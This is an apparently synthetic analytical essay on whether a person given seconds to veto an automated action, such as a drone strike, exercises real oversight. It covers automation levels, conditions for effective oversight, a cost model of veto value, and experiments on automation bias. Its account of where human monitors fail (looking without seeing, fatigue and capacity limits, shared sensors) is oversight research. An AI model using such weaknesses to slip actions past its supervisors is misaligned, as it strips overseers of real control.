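# Veto windows: can a human who has only seconds to stop an automated action exercise real oversight?

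## What a veto window is and what would make it real oversight

A veto window is the time between the announcement of an automated action and its execution, during which a person can stop it. If nobody objects before the time runs out, the action goes ahead. Designers choose this arrangement when waiting for permission would be too dangerous, as it can be in air defence, and running the machine without a supervisor seems too risky. It also lets an organisation claim that a human supervises the machine. Engineers, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have all asked, usually in different terms, whether a person with a stop button and a few seconds to use it is supervising the machine.

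In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines an armed drone whose AI software detects what it classifies as enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area. The software predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, alerts the operators and requests authority to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor refused. With one second left, the drone fires, and six noncombatants die.

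The operator has a veto and at most fourteen seconds to use it. The drone's message looks like a request for permission, but silence counts as permission. The time limit came from the vehicle's movement and was not chosen with a human in mind.

### What silence does

Military writers sort automated systems by the human's role in the "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop (the philosopher Wood (2026) says "off-the-loop"), nobody can guide or override the system once it is running.

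Engineers have a second pair of terms that describes vetoes more precisely. Under management by consent, the system acts only if the human approves, while under management by exception it acts unless the human objects. The operator, screen and two buttons can be the same in both cases, but if the operator is distracted or undecided, the strike is blocked under management by consent and goes ahead under management by exception.

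Requiring human consent is not always the safer rule. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that warns the crew of an approaching aircraft and advises a manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb, climb". *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) explains that pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, though they may disregard the advice when they are sure it is wrong. The system that Inagaki describes cannot fly the manoeuvre itself. This is management by consent, and if the crew freezes, the aircraft stays on a collision course. Inagaki also discusses a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded to a ground-proximity alert at once, but they had earlier extended the speed brake and failed to stow it. A mechanism that retracted the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. Whether a machine should act or wait when the human does nothing depends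 on which mistake is worse and how often the machine is right.

### The ten levels

The best-known attempt to put these arrangements in order comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their interest was in supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, rather than operating it by hand. They proposed ten levels, running from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and later writers mostly use a version close to this one:

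| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a restricted time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
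| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person |

At level 6, the veto window, the machine announces an action and then carries it out unless a person stops it in time. At level 5 it needs a person's approval before it acts, and at level 7 it tells the person only afterwards. Whether level 6 is closer to level 5 or level 7 depends on the length of the window. With a window of a tenth of a second, the announcement is effectively a level 7 notice that arrives slightly early. With a window of a day, a conscientious supervisor has nearly everything level 5 would give, except that the action still goes ahead if the supervisor is absent.

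The roboticist Noel Sharkey adapted the idea to weapons. His *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) ranks five levels of control from best to worst. At the first, which is the ideal, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the third, a program selects the target and a human must approve it. At the fourth, the human has a restricted time to veto the attack, and at the fifth, the weapon attacks with no human involvement.

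### Why the earlier stages matter

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work a machine can take over into four stages, which are more relevant to vetoes than the ten levels are. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, and a designer can set a different level of automation for each.

Inagaki illustrates the stages with cockpit examples. At the first stage, sensors may detect an engine fire during take-off, but the fire bell does not ring until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, because too much information at the wrong moment is itself harmful. At the second, a terrain-warning system compares the aircraft's position with a database and shows the ground ahead in green, amber or red. The collision-avoidance advice belongs to the third stage because it picks one manoeuvre out of several. The fourth stage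 is the manoeuvre itself, which pilots still mostly carry out themselves.

A veto comes between the third stage and the fourth, and the person often has no part in anything before it. In Trabucco's case, the software found the vehicle, classified the people in it, predicted its route and selected the strike. The operator may refuse, but everything on the screen comes from the same software that selected the strike. If the software has misclassified the people as enemies, the screen will still show a clearly labelled enemy vehicle. To find the mistake, the operator needs information from another source, such as a second sensor, a radio call or personal knowledge of that road, and fifteen seconds is not long to get it.

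In an example from Sharkey, an operator who assumes the screen shows the whole situation may mistake a man firing a rifle for a hostile target. A quick look around might reveal that the man is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats. Presentation matters too, even when the data are correct. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to a 95 percent probability that the target is an enemy than to a 5 percent probability that it is not, although the two figures mean the same thing.

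The same dependence can also make a short window sufficient. Suppose the operator had followed the vehicle for an hour, seen who got into it, and already considered whether to strike. Fifteen seconds might then be ample, because the operator would have little left to do except say no. So the length of a window means little unless one also knows how much of the first three stages the person has worked through before the countdown starts.

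### What the scale leaves out

Critics mainly object that scales of this kind describe the machine but cover little of the human's work. Two systems can both be rated level 6 even though one gives a rested supervisor ten minutes per decision and the other gives a tired supervisor eight seconds, forty times an hour.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman makes a related objection in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where he calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting". A single line from human control to computer autonomy implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. In a veto window, a button that pauses the countdown or a display of the evidence against the proposed action gives the supervisor more control while keeping the machine at level 6.

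In an exchange with the engineer David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of automation levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the gap between what the models predict and what researchers observe is frustrating. They want researchers to spend less effort on constrained, artificial tasks and more on the problems of people who design real operating environments.

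Wickens (2017), who co-wrote the 2000 paper, defends the scheme in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that researchers can simplify or elaborate it and that the resulting model of trade-offs can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. That limited claim seems about right. The scale is still the quickest way to state what happens by default, and the four stages show where to look for the human's missing knowledge, but neither can predict whether a given supervisor will catch a given error.

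### How a supervisor goes wrong

Two ideas from psychology fill part of that gap. The first, situation awareness, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. The drone operator must see the vehicle, understand who is in it, and predict where it and the missile will be in ten seconds. A person who joins at the last stage has to work all of this out from scratch before the veto window closes.

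Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. Following bad advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm is an error of omission. Under a veto rule, a supervisor commits an error of commission by doing nothing. A wrong action appears on the screen, the supervisor trusts it, and the time runs out. An observer could not tell this apart from careful agreement. A veto mostly cannot prevent errors of omission, because no countdown begins if the system fails to announce a threat or acts without an announcement.

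*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that the bias is especially likely when a system works reliably, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, this can become what Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". This poses a difficulty for veto windows, because a more reliable machine gives its supervisor less reason to look and fewer errors to learn from.

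The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to eliminate them from the system. Yet the classic approach to automation still expects operators to take over in abnormal conditions. Veto windows have a similar problem, because designers usually add them where people are too slow to make the decision, then rely on a person to make it within seconds.

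### Four conditions

None of this proves that a veto can't be real oversight, but it does call for a test of when it is. Sterz and colleagues offer the clearest one. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. On their definition, an oversight person is effective if and only if that person has causal power (the power to change the outcome), epistemic access (access to what one needs to know), self-control (fitness to judge and act) and fitting intentions (the right motivation).

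Requiring causal power rules out "pseudo-options", where the person only seems able to influence the system. Examples are a broken stop button and an organisation that routinely ignores the supervisor's input. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a button that halts a whole production line counts even if the person dreads pressing it. The condition can also fail when the chance to override lasts only a split second, because the person may be physically unable to press the button in time.

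Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what an intervention would do. The knowledge need not be perfect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides epistemic access into three questions that apply well to a countdown: whether the right information is available in time, whether the supervisor can notice the part that matters, and whether the supervisor can interpret it correctly. A veto window can fail on any of these. The crucial information may be in another system, appear too briefly to notice, or be clearly visible but mean nothing to someone without the training.

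Even a very short veto window can meet the condition of self-control. Sterz and colleagues imagine a supervisor who sees a factory robot milliseconds away from injuring a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision and as effective oversight. They acknowledge that one could instead call it an instinctive reaction, in which case their definition would need a small change. In their account, self-control is defeated by severe lack of sleep, intoxication, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, such as watching over a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing ever happens.

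Incentives can undermine the fourth condition even though most supervisors do not want disasters. Sterz and colleagues point out that a duty to report each override may discourage people from overriding when they expect to have no good explanation for it. In a veto window, a veto leaves a record that someone will question, while letting the action proceed usually leaves none. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's outputs quickly rather than examining them critically.

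The factory robot's supervisor has far less time than the drone's operator but exercises real oversight. The operator has up to fourteen seconds and probably does not, although a refusal would presumably have stopped the strike and nothing suggests bad intentions. The supervisor can see at a glance that a worker is in the robot arm's path, and stopping the arm is almost certainly right. The operator needs longer to work out whether the people in a vehicle are combatants, and holding fire carries its own risks. A veto window should therefore be judged by whether a person can find out, in the time available, that this particular action is a mistake, rather than by whether they can react in time.

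According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a supervisor who lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent a harm was not morally responsible for preventing it, even if doing so was part of their job.

### A stricter test and a looser one

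Some campaigners would reject a veto window of any length. The British organisation Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, listed three elements: adequate information, accountability, and a positive action by a human operator to start the attack. The third element rules out management by exception, because silence is not a positive action. Trabucco grants that supervision falls short of this standard but objects to the standard because it gives up the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. That loss of speed is a serious drawback, but it is not evidence that a veto is a good substitute for a positive action.

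Wood, by contrast, argues that a person can control a machine without being able to intervene at the moment it acts. A person who sets an office thermostat in the morning controls the temperature all day, even if nobody can change the setting until the next morning. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold, the person who forgot about the visit is at fault, but the thermostat was under control throughout. Wood argues that commanders can likewise control a weapon by limiting in advance where, when and against what it may operate. He also accepts that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee control, since that person may have no real understanding of the machine or its surroundings.

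If Wood is right, a system with a useless veto may still be under human control, because somebody set sensible limits beforehand. But the planner exercises that control, not the person at the screen, and it does not help in situations the planner did not foresee, which are usually the ones people want a veto for.

### Harm reduced

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the four conditions vague, which weakens them as a test. Knowledge must be "sufficient" and intentions "fitting". Effectiveness comes in degrees, and they leave open how much of it a given setting requires. Two honest inspectors could therefore disagree about whether the same control room meets the conditions.

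Gaube and colleagues offer a measure that can settle some of these disputes. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity with the goal of mitigating risk, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For a veto window, the natural test is to compare the system with its supervisor to the same system running alone. A supervisor who never vetoes anything does not reduce the harm, however attentive they look. For a supervisor who does veto, the test has to count both the errors they stopped and the correct actions they stopped, since a vetoed interception may let a real missile through. Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

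The measure is hard to apply where errors are rare, because years may pass without enough of them to compare, and a lucky veto proves little. In such cases, only the conditions can be inspected in advance, which is a good reason to keep both the measure and the conditions. Oversight may also reduce harm indirectly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which stops or changes single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study the pattern and redesign the system. A supervisor whose objections always come two seconds too late prevents nothing through the veto window. But if the developers read those objections and correct the software, the supervisor has still reduced harm, without having to react within seconds.

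## A model of what a veto is worth

A little arithmetic is enough to compare a supervised machine with the same machine running alone. Suppose a machine announces a series of actions, each either correct or wrong. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the harm it does if it runs, and C the cost of stopping an action that was correct, for instance an interception that would have saved a building. The supervisor has a hit rate h, which is the share of wrong actions they stop, and a false veto rate f, which is the share of correct actions they stop. On average, per action, the veto is then worth

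V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·C

Here p·h·L is the harm the supervisor prevents, and (1 − p)·f·C is the good they also prevent. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

Take some invented numbers. One action in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001), and a wrong action does 1,000 units of harm. The supervisor stops 14% of the wrong actions and 3% of the correct ones. Over a million actions, the results depend on C as follows:

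| | C = 1 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided (140 wrong actions stopped) | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Good lost (29,970 correct actions stopped) | 29,970 | 299,700 |
| Net value of the veto | +110,030 | −159,700 |
| Net value per action | about +0.11 | about −0.16 |

The supervisor behaves the same way in both columns, letting 86% of the wrong actions through and stopping a wrong action with only about one veto in 215. The veto is still worth having when C is 1, but it does more harm than good when C is 10. It breaks even when C is about 4.7.

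Rearranging the formula shows why. The veto adds value when h/f is greater than (1 − p)·C divided by p·L, which is the good the machine does when left alone divided by the harm it does. The higher this ratio, the better the supervisor has to be at telling wrong actions from correct ones. At C = 1 the good and the harm are almost equal, so the machine is barely worth switching on and even a poor supervisor improves it. At C = 10 the good outweighs the harm ten to one. A supervisor then helps only if they are at least ten times as likely to stop a wrong action as a correct one, and the one modelled here is less than five times as likely.

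### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor may have a low hit rate because they cannot tell wrong actions from correct ones, or because they can but hesitate to veto. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker propose using it to study how people detect errors in AI output (*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, 2024).

The supervisor feels some degree of suspicion about each announced action. Wrong actions tend to look more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong actions and for correct ones, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the supervisor vetoes. Lowering it raises both the hit rate and the false veto rate.

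If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both groups, a hit rate of 14% and a false veto rate of 3% imply a sensitivity of about 0.8. That is poor, but the same supervisor could do quite different things with it:

| Criterion | Hit rate | False veto rate | Value at C = 1 | Value at C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes almost never | 0.7% | 0.05% | +0.006 | +0.001 |
| As in the example | 14% | 3% | +0.11 | −0.16 |
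| Vetoes readily | 66% | 34% | +0.31 | −2.79 |

At C = 1, the supervisor in the example stops too few actions and should stop about a third of them. At C = 10, they stop too many, and with such weak evidence they should almost never intervene. A supervisor with the right criterion never makes matters worse, because they can always do nothing, but at C = 10 the most they can add is 0.001 per action. Urging them to be more vigilant would not change this, but better evidence would. With a sensitivity of 2 and the best criterion, the veto is worth about 0.28 per action even at C = 10.

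Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. In the example, a supervisor who never vetoes is right 99.9% of the time, while the one who catches 14% of errors is right only 97% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two forensic analysts who get identical results from different AI tools, although each tool encourages a different strategy for weighing evidence. A habit of approving also doesn't prove that a supervisor is lazy. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), leaning towards acceptance improves a person's accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate.

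With a sensitivity of zero, h equals f, so the supervisor is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce an action and wait for a human who may stop it. If the human's choice is unrelated to the merit of the action, announcing it is never better than the better of the other two options. For example, the paper says a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child a big red off switch.

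### When an ideal supervisor should veto

Let q be the probability that this particular action is wrong, given everything the supervisor has seen. Letting it run costs q·L on average, and stopping it costs (1 − q)·C. The supervisor should therefore veto when q·L is greater than (1 − q)·C, which is the same as

q > C / (L + C)

With L at 1,000 and C at 10, the threshold is just under 1%, so a supervisor who is 98% sure that the action is fine should still stop it. Banks do something similar with card payments. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) points out that refusing a large payment can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's illustrative example, a bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, but should refuse a $10 payment only once it passes about 40%.

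Before looking at any evidence, the supervisor in the example should put the chance of an error at 0.1%. Reaching even the low threshold of 1% takes evidence about ten times as likely to come from a wrong action as from a correct one. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses an equivalent formula for the operator of an automated weapon.

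An ideal supervisor will also look incompetent, because about 99 in 100 of their vetoes at the threshold stop a correct action. If managers count those vetoes as mistakes, they push the threshold away from the level that the costs justify.

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient can also order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore sets two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat without further testing above the higher one, and test first in between. A short veto window removes the option to test first, while a pause button restores it and also reduces the loss from stopping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to provide graduated interventions, from slowing an agent down and pausing it to isolating it and shutting it off. If a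 pause means a loss of 1 and a shutdown a loss of 10, the supervisor can justify pausing on much weaker suspicions.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that must choose between acting and asking. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that an AI agent with well-calibrated estimates of its own accuracy should ask a human when its chance of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of the human's labour cost to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%. They tested eight language models and found implicit thresholds from about 53% to over 90%, which differed widely even between models from the same developer. Changing the model may therefore change how many actions reach an organisation's supervisor, and how many of those are wrong, even if the veto stays the same.

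### What silence does

Douer and Meyer conclude that a human in the loop and a human on the loop can make the same contribution, since both weigh the same information and choose whether to engage. But their model leaves out time, so the human always makes a choice. The two designs differ when the human does not answer, because only the system with a human on the loop then engages.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supervisor fails to respond in time in 40% of cases and catches 70% of the errors they review. Under a veto design, the supervisor stops 42% of wrong actions (70% of the 60% they review). Under a consent design, unanswered actions do not run, so the system stops that 42% plus the 40% that nobody reviewed, or 82% in total. It also blocks 40% of the correct actions, before counting any that the supervisor refuses by mistake.

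The designs differ only when the supervisor doesn't answer. On average, blocking an unanswered action prevents p·L of harm and gives up (1 − p)·C of good, so consent is the better rule when p is greater than C/(L + C). The ideal supervisor uses the same threshold, but applies it to a judgement about the particular action instead of the machine's general error rate. With one error in a thousand and C at 10, consent prevents 0.4 more units of harm per action than the veto but gives up 4 units of good, so the veto is clearly better. With one error in twenty, consent prevents 20 more units of harm and gives up 3.8 units of good, so consent is better.

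The calculation assumes that the supervisor is as likely to miss the deadline on a correct action as on a wrong one, which seems doubtful. Trabucco's drone operator was still deliberating when time ran out, and people presumably deliberate longest over actions that look wrong to them. If the supervisor misses the deadline twice as often on wrong actions as on correct ones, consent becomes the better rule at about half the error rate calculated under the original assumption.

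### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect a person's hit rate to fall as the machine gets better. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who was once experienced may be inexperienced after years of monitoring. Knowledge of the process also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and people acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators would not have.

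A supervisor with a veto needs less of the manual skill, since they only have to press a button, but they still need the knowledge and a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must act quickly without that preparation has minimal information to act on.

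Bainbridge also saw a difficulty that training cannot remove. If a computer decides faster than a person, using more information and more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for some vetoes, because a person who cannot recompute a missile's trajectory may still know that the building it will hit is a school.

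In the formula, a more reliable machine means a lower p. Suppose the developers cut errors to one in ten thousand and the supervisor, out of practice, now catches 7% of them instead of 14%. If the false veto rate stays at 3%, the veto that gained 0.11 per action at C = 1 now loses about 0.02. Most of the change comes from the lower error rate, which would have produced a loss even if the supervisor still caught 14% of errors. The supervisor might also make fewer false vetoes, which would reduce the loss, but someone would have to measure that.

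Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response for failures that develop within a few seconds, and advised against building the process if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of published cases, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

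### What the model leaves out

h varies with the conditions of work, which a single number can't show. It falls to zero when the window is too short to use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures, classifies 60 of 695 cases as ones in which the problem was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action. h may also drop along with p, even in a supervisor who has lost no skill, because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see.

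Sending a reviewer more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a certain number of requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. The test set was 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending everything to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though some dangerous actions then ran without review. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages mean little. The simulation does show that a designer cannot treat h as fixed when choosing how many actions to send for review.

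The formula also has no term for the supervisor's time. A veto that gains 0.11 per action is not worthwhile if the time spent reviewing each action is worth 0.2.

The overlap between the human's errors and the machine's is the hardest thing to estimate. Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the machine observe unrelated properties of a target, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature, and that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is. Even under these favourable assumptions, the human accounts for less than 20% of what determines the outcome once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and for almost nothing once it is more than three times as sensitive.

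A veto is worth less if the supervisor and the automated system rely on the same sensor. Suppose half of all wrong actions come from a misclassification that also determines what appears on the supervisor's screen. These actions look correct to the supervisor, who therefore stops only 3% of them, the same as the false veto rate. If the supervisor catches 90% of the other wrong actions, the overall hit rate is 46.5%. A test that included only those other errors would give a hit rate of 90%.

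## Laboratory experiments on trusting and monitoring automation

Psychologists have measured something close to a hit rate since the early 1990s, although the 14% hit rate in the worked example does not come from any experiment. They usually put a student in a simulated cockpit or control room, provide an automated aid that is nearly always right, and count how often the student goes along with it when it is wrong.

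### Monitoring as a second job

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), likewise found more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

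When the participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability was constant. A supervisor's other duties may therefore matter as much to a veto as the length of the window. But half an hour is short compared with a night shift, so the result doesn't rule out the boredom that worries Sterz and colleagues.

### Missed events and false prompts

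The best-known error rates come from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges. A gauge that went into the red stayed there for 10 seconds, and students who didn't respond in that time missed the event. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the map and gauges were always right.

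Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong prompt on another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong prompts, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong prompts.

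The students had to press a button to follow a prompt, so this was management by consent. A student who overlooked a wrong prompt therefore counted as having stopped it. Such lapses probably account for little of the 35%, because the students made errors on only about 6% of the events that the aid announced correctly.

Students with the aid did better overall, handling an average of 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. But the aid's prompts were right on 88 events, so a machine that carried them out automatically would have done almost as well as the student and the aid together. The students correctly handled about 5.6 of the 12 events the aid got wrong, but mishandled about 5 of the 88 it got right. A veto rule would presumably have prevented most of those 5 errors.

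Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Saying this correlated fairly strongly (0.66) with following wrong prompts.

### Looking without seeing

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave a harder task to people with more training. They taught 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule, in which valves leak or stick and sensors fail. A quarter of the students diagnosed and repaired every fault by hand. The rest had an aid that named the fault. In one version the aid also listed the repairs, and in another it carried them out once the student confirmed. To check a diagnosis, students had to click open two to four readings and, for the most complex faults, also try two control actions. In the main part of the experiment, the aid diagnosed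 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed one.

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who accepted the wrong diagnosis ranged from 36% to 50% across the three versions of the aid, but with only 14 people in each group these differences mean little. Manzey and colleagues cite two other experiments in which wrong advice did more damage when the aid recommended a response than when it only described the situation. In one of them, pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail.

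Surprisingly, click records showed that 11 of the 18 students who accepted the aid's diagnosis had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on these readings than on earlier faults, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and tested for it in a second experiment by stopping the simulation straight after the decision and questioning the students. This time 11 students accepted a wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Four of these 5 could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low.

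The numbers are small, but they matter for anyone who audits a veto. A log may show that the supervisor opened the right screens before the veto window closed, even if the supervisor took in nothing that contradicted the machine.

### A veto with a fixed clock

Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) that tested a veto on essentially the same task. One aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Another also made the repairs unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed time. Operators with the veto spent more time cross-checking the diagnoses and coped better when the automation later failed completely.

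The 2012 experiment found the opposite tendency when the aid waited for confirmation. Students whose aid would make the repairs as soon as they confirmed took 21 seconds on average to issue the correct repair order, while the other aided groups took about 28. The faster group also skipped more of the control actions needed to check the most complex faults. These students may have hurried because confirming sooner started the repair sooner. Supervisors with a fixed veto window have no such reason to hurry, because the repair starts at the same time however fast they decide.

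If that explanation is right, it supports veto windows that are long enough for the checks. There is little evidence for the explanation, though, and Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the 2002 results hard to interpret.

### After the first failure

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, also tested how experience changes people's checking. The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and it had already given half of them one at the beginning. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

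Students did not make more errors after a long run of correct diagnoses than after a short one, which suggests that carelessness does not simply build up with every correct diagnosis. Of the students with no earlier failure, 6 out of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 out of 22 did so after 20. However, the difference was not significant, and a few hours in a laboratory may be too short for carelessness to build up.

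After the early failure, students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. Over the session they opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the group that had seen no failure, and did not take significantly longer. Deliberate failures during training therefore look like a safeguard that adds little checking time, though one session can't show whether the habit would last for years.

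### Experts, crews and instructions

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that experts and teams make these errors too, not just students working alone, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which professional pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available, yet nearly all shut down the engine. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

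Another of Skitka's experiments compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the simulated flying task, and the pairs did no better. Averaged over all conditions, participants followed 54% of the wrong prompts. If two people at that level caught errors independently, and either could stop the action, a pair would follow only about 29%. However, Skitka had given the co-pilots multiplication problems to solve, so their attention was often elsewhere.

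In the same experiment, Skitka told one group of students that they could verify the aid's prompts, told a second group that they must, and taught a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. The third group followed 2.6 of the 6 wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.8 in the first group. Telling students that they must verify made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every prompt. None of the instructions reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

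The claim that the bias "cannot be prevented" is right if it means that training does not eliminate it, but training can still help. In Skitka's experiment the hit rate rose from about 36% to 57%, and in Manzey's the experience of a failure raised it from about 80% to 95%. The tasks differ too much to compare the two methods directly. A printed reminder evidently does not get people to engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. The most effective designs actively promote both, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite.

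### Seconds to identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. They then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestion was sometimes wrong. In a control condition, they received no suggestion.

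Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little more background tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The study provides little evidence about the effect of real expertise, because "background" combined knowledge with familiarity and experience, and Kahn and colleagues later noted that only 25 of the 9,000 participants had answered the knowledge questions correctly.

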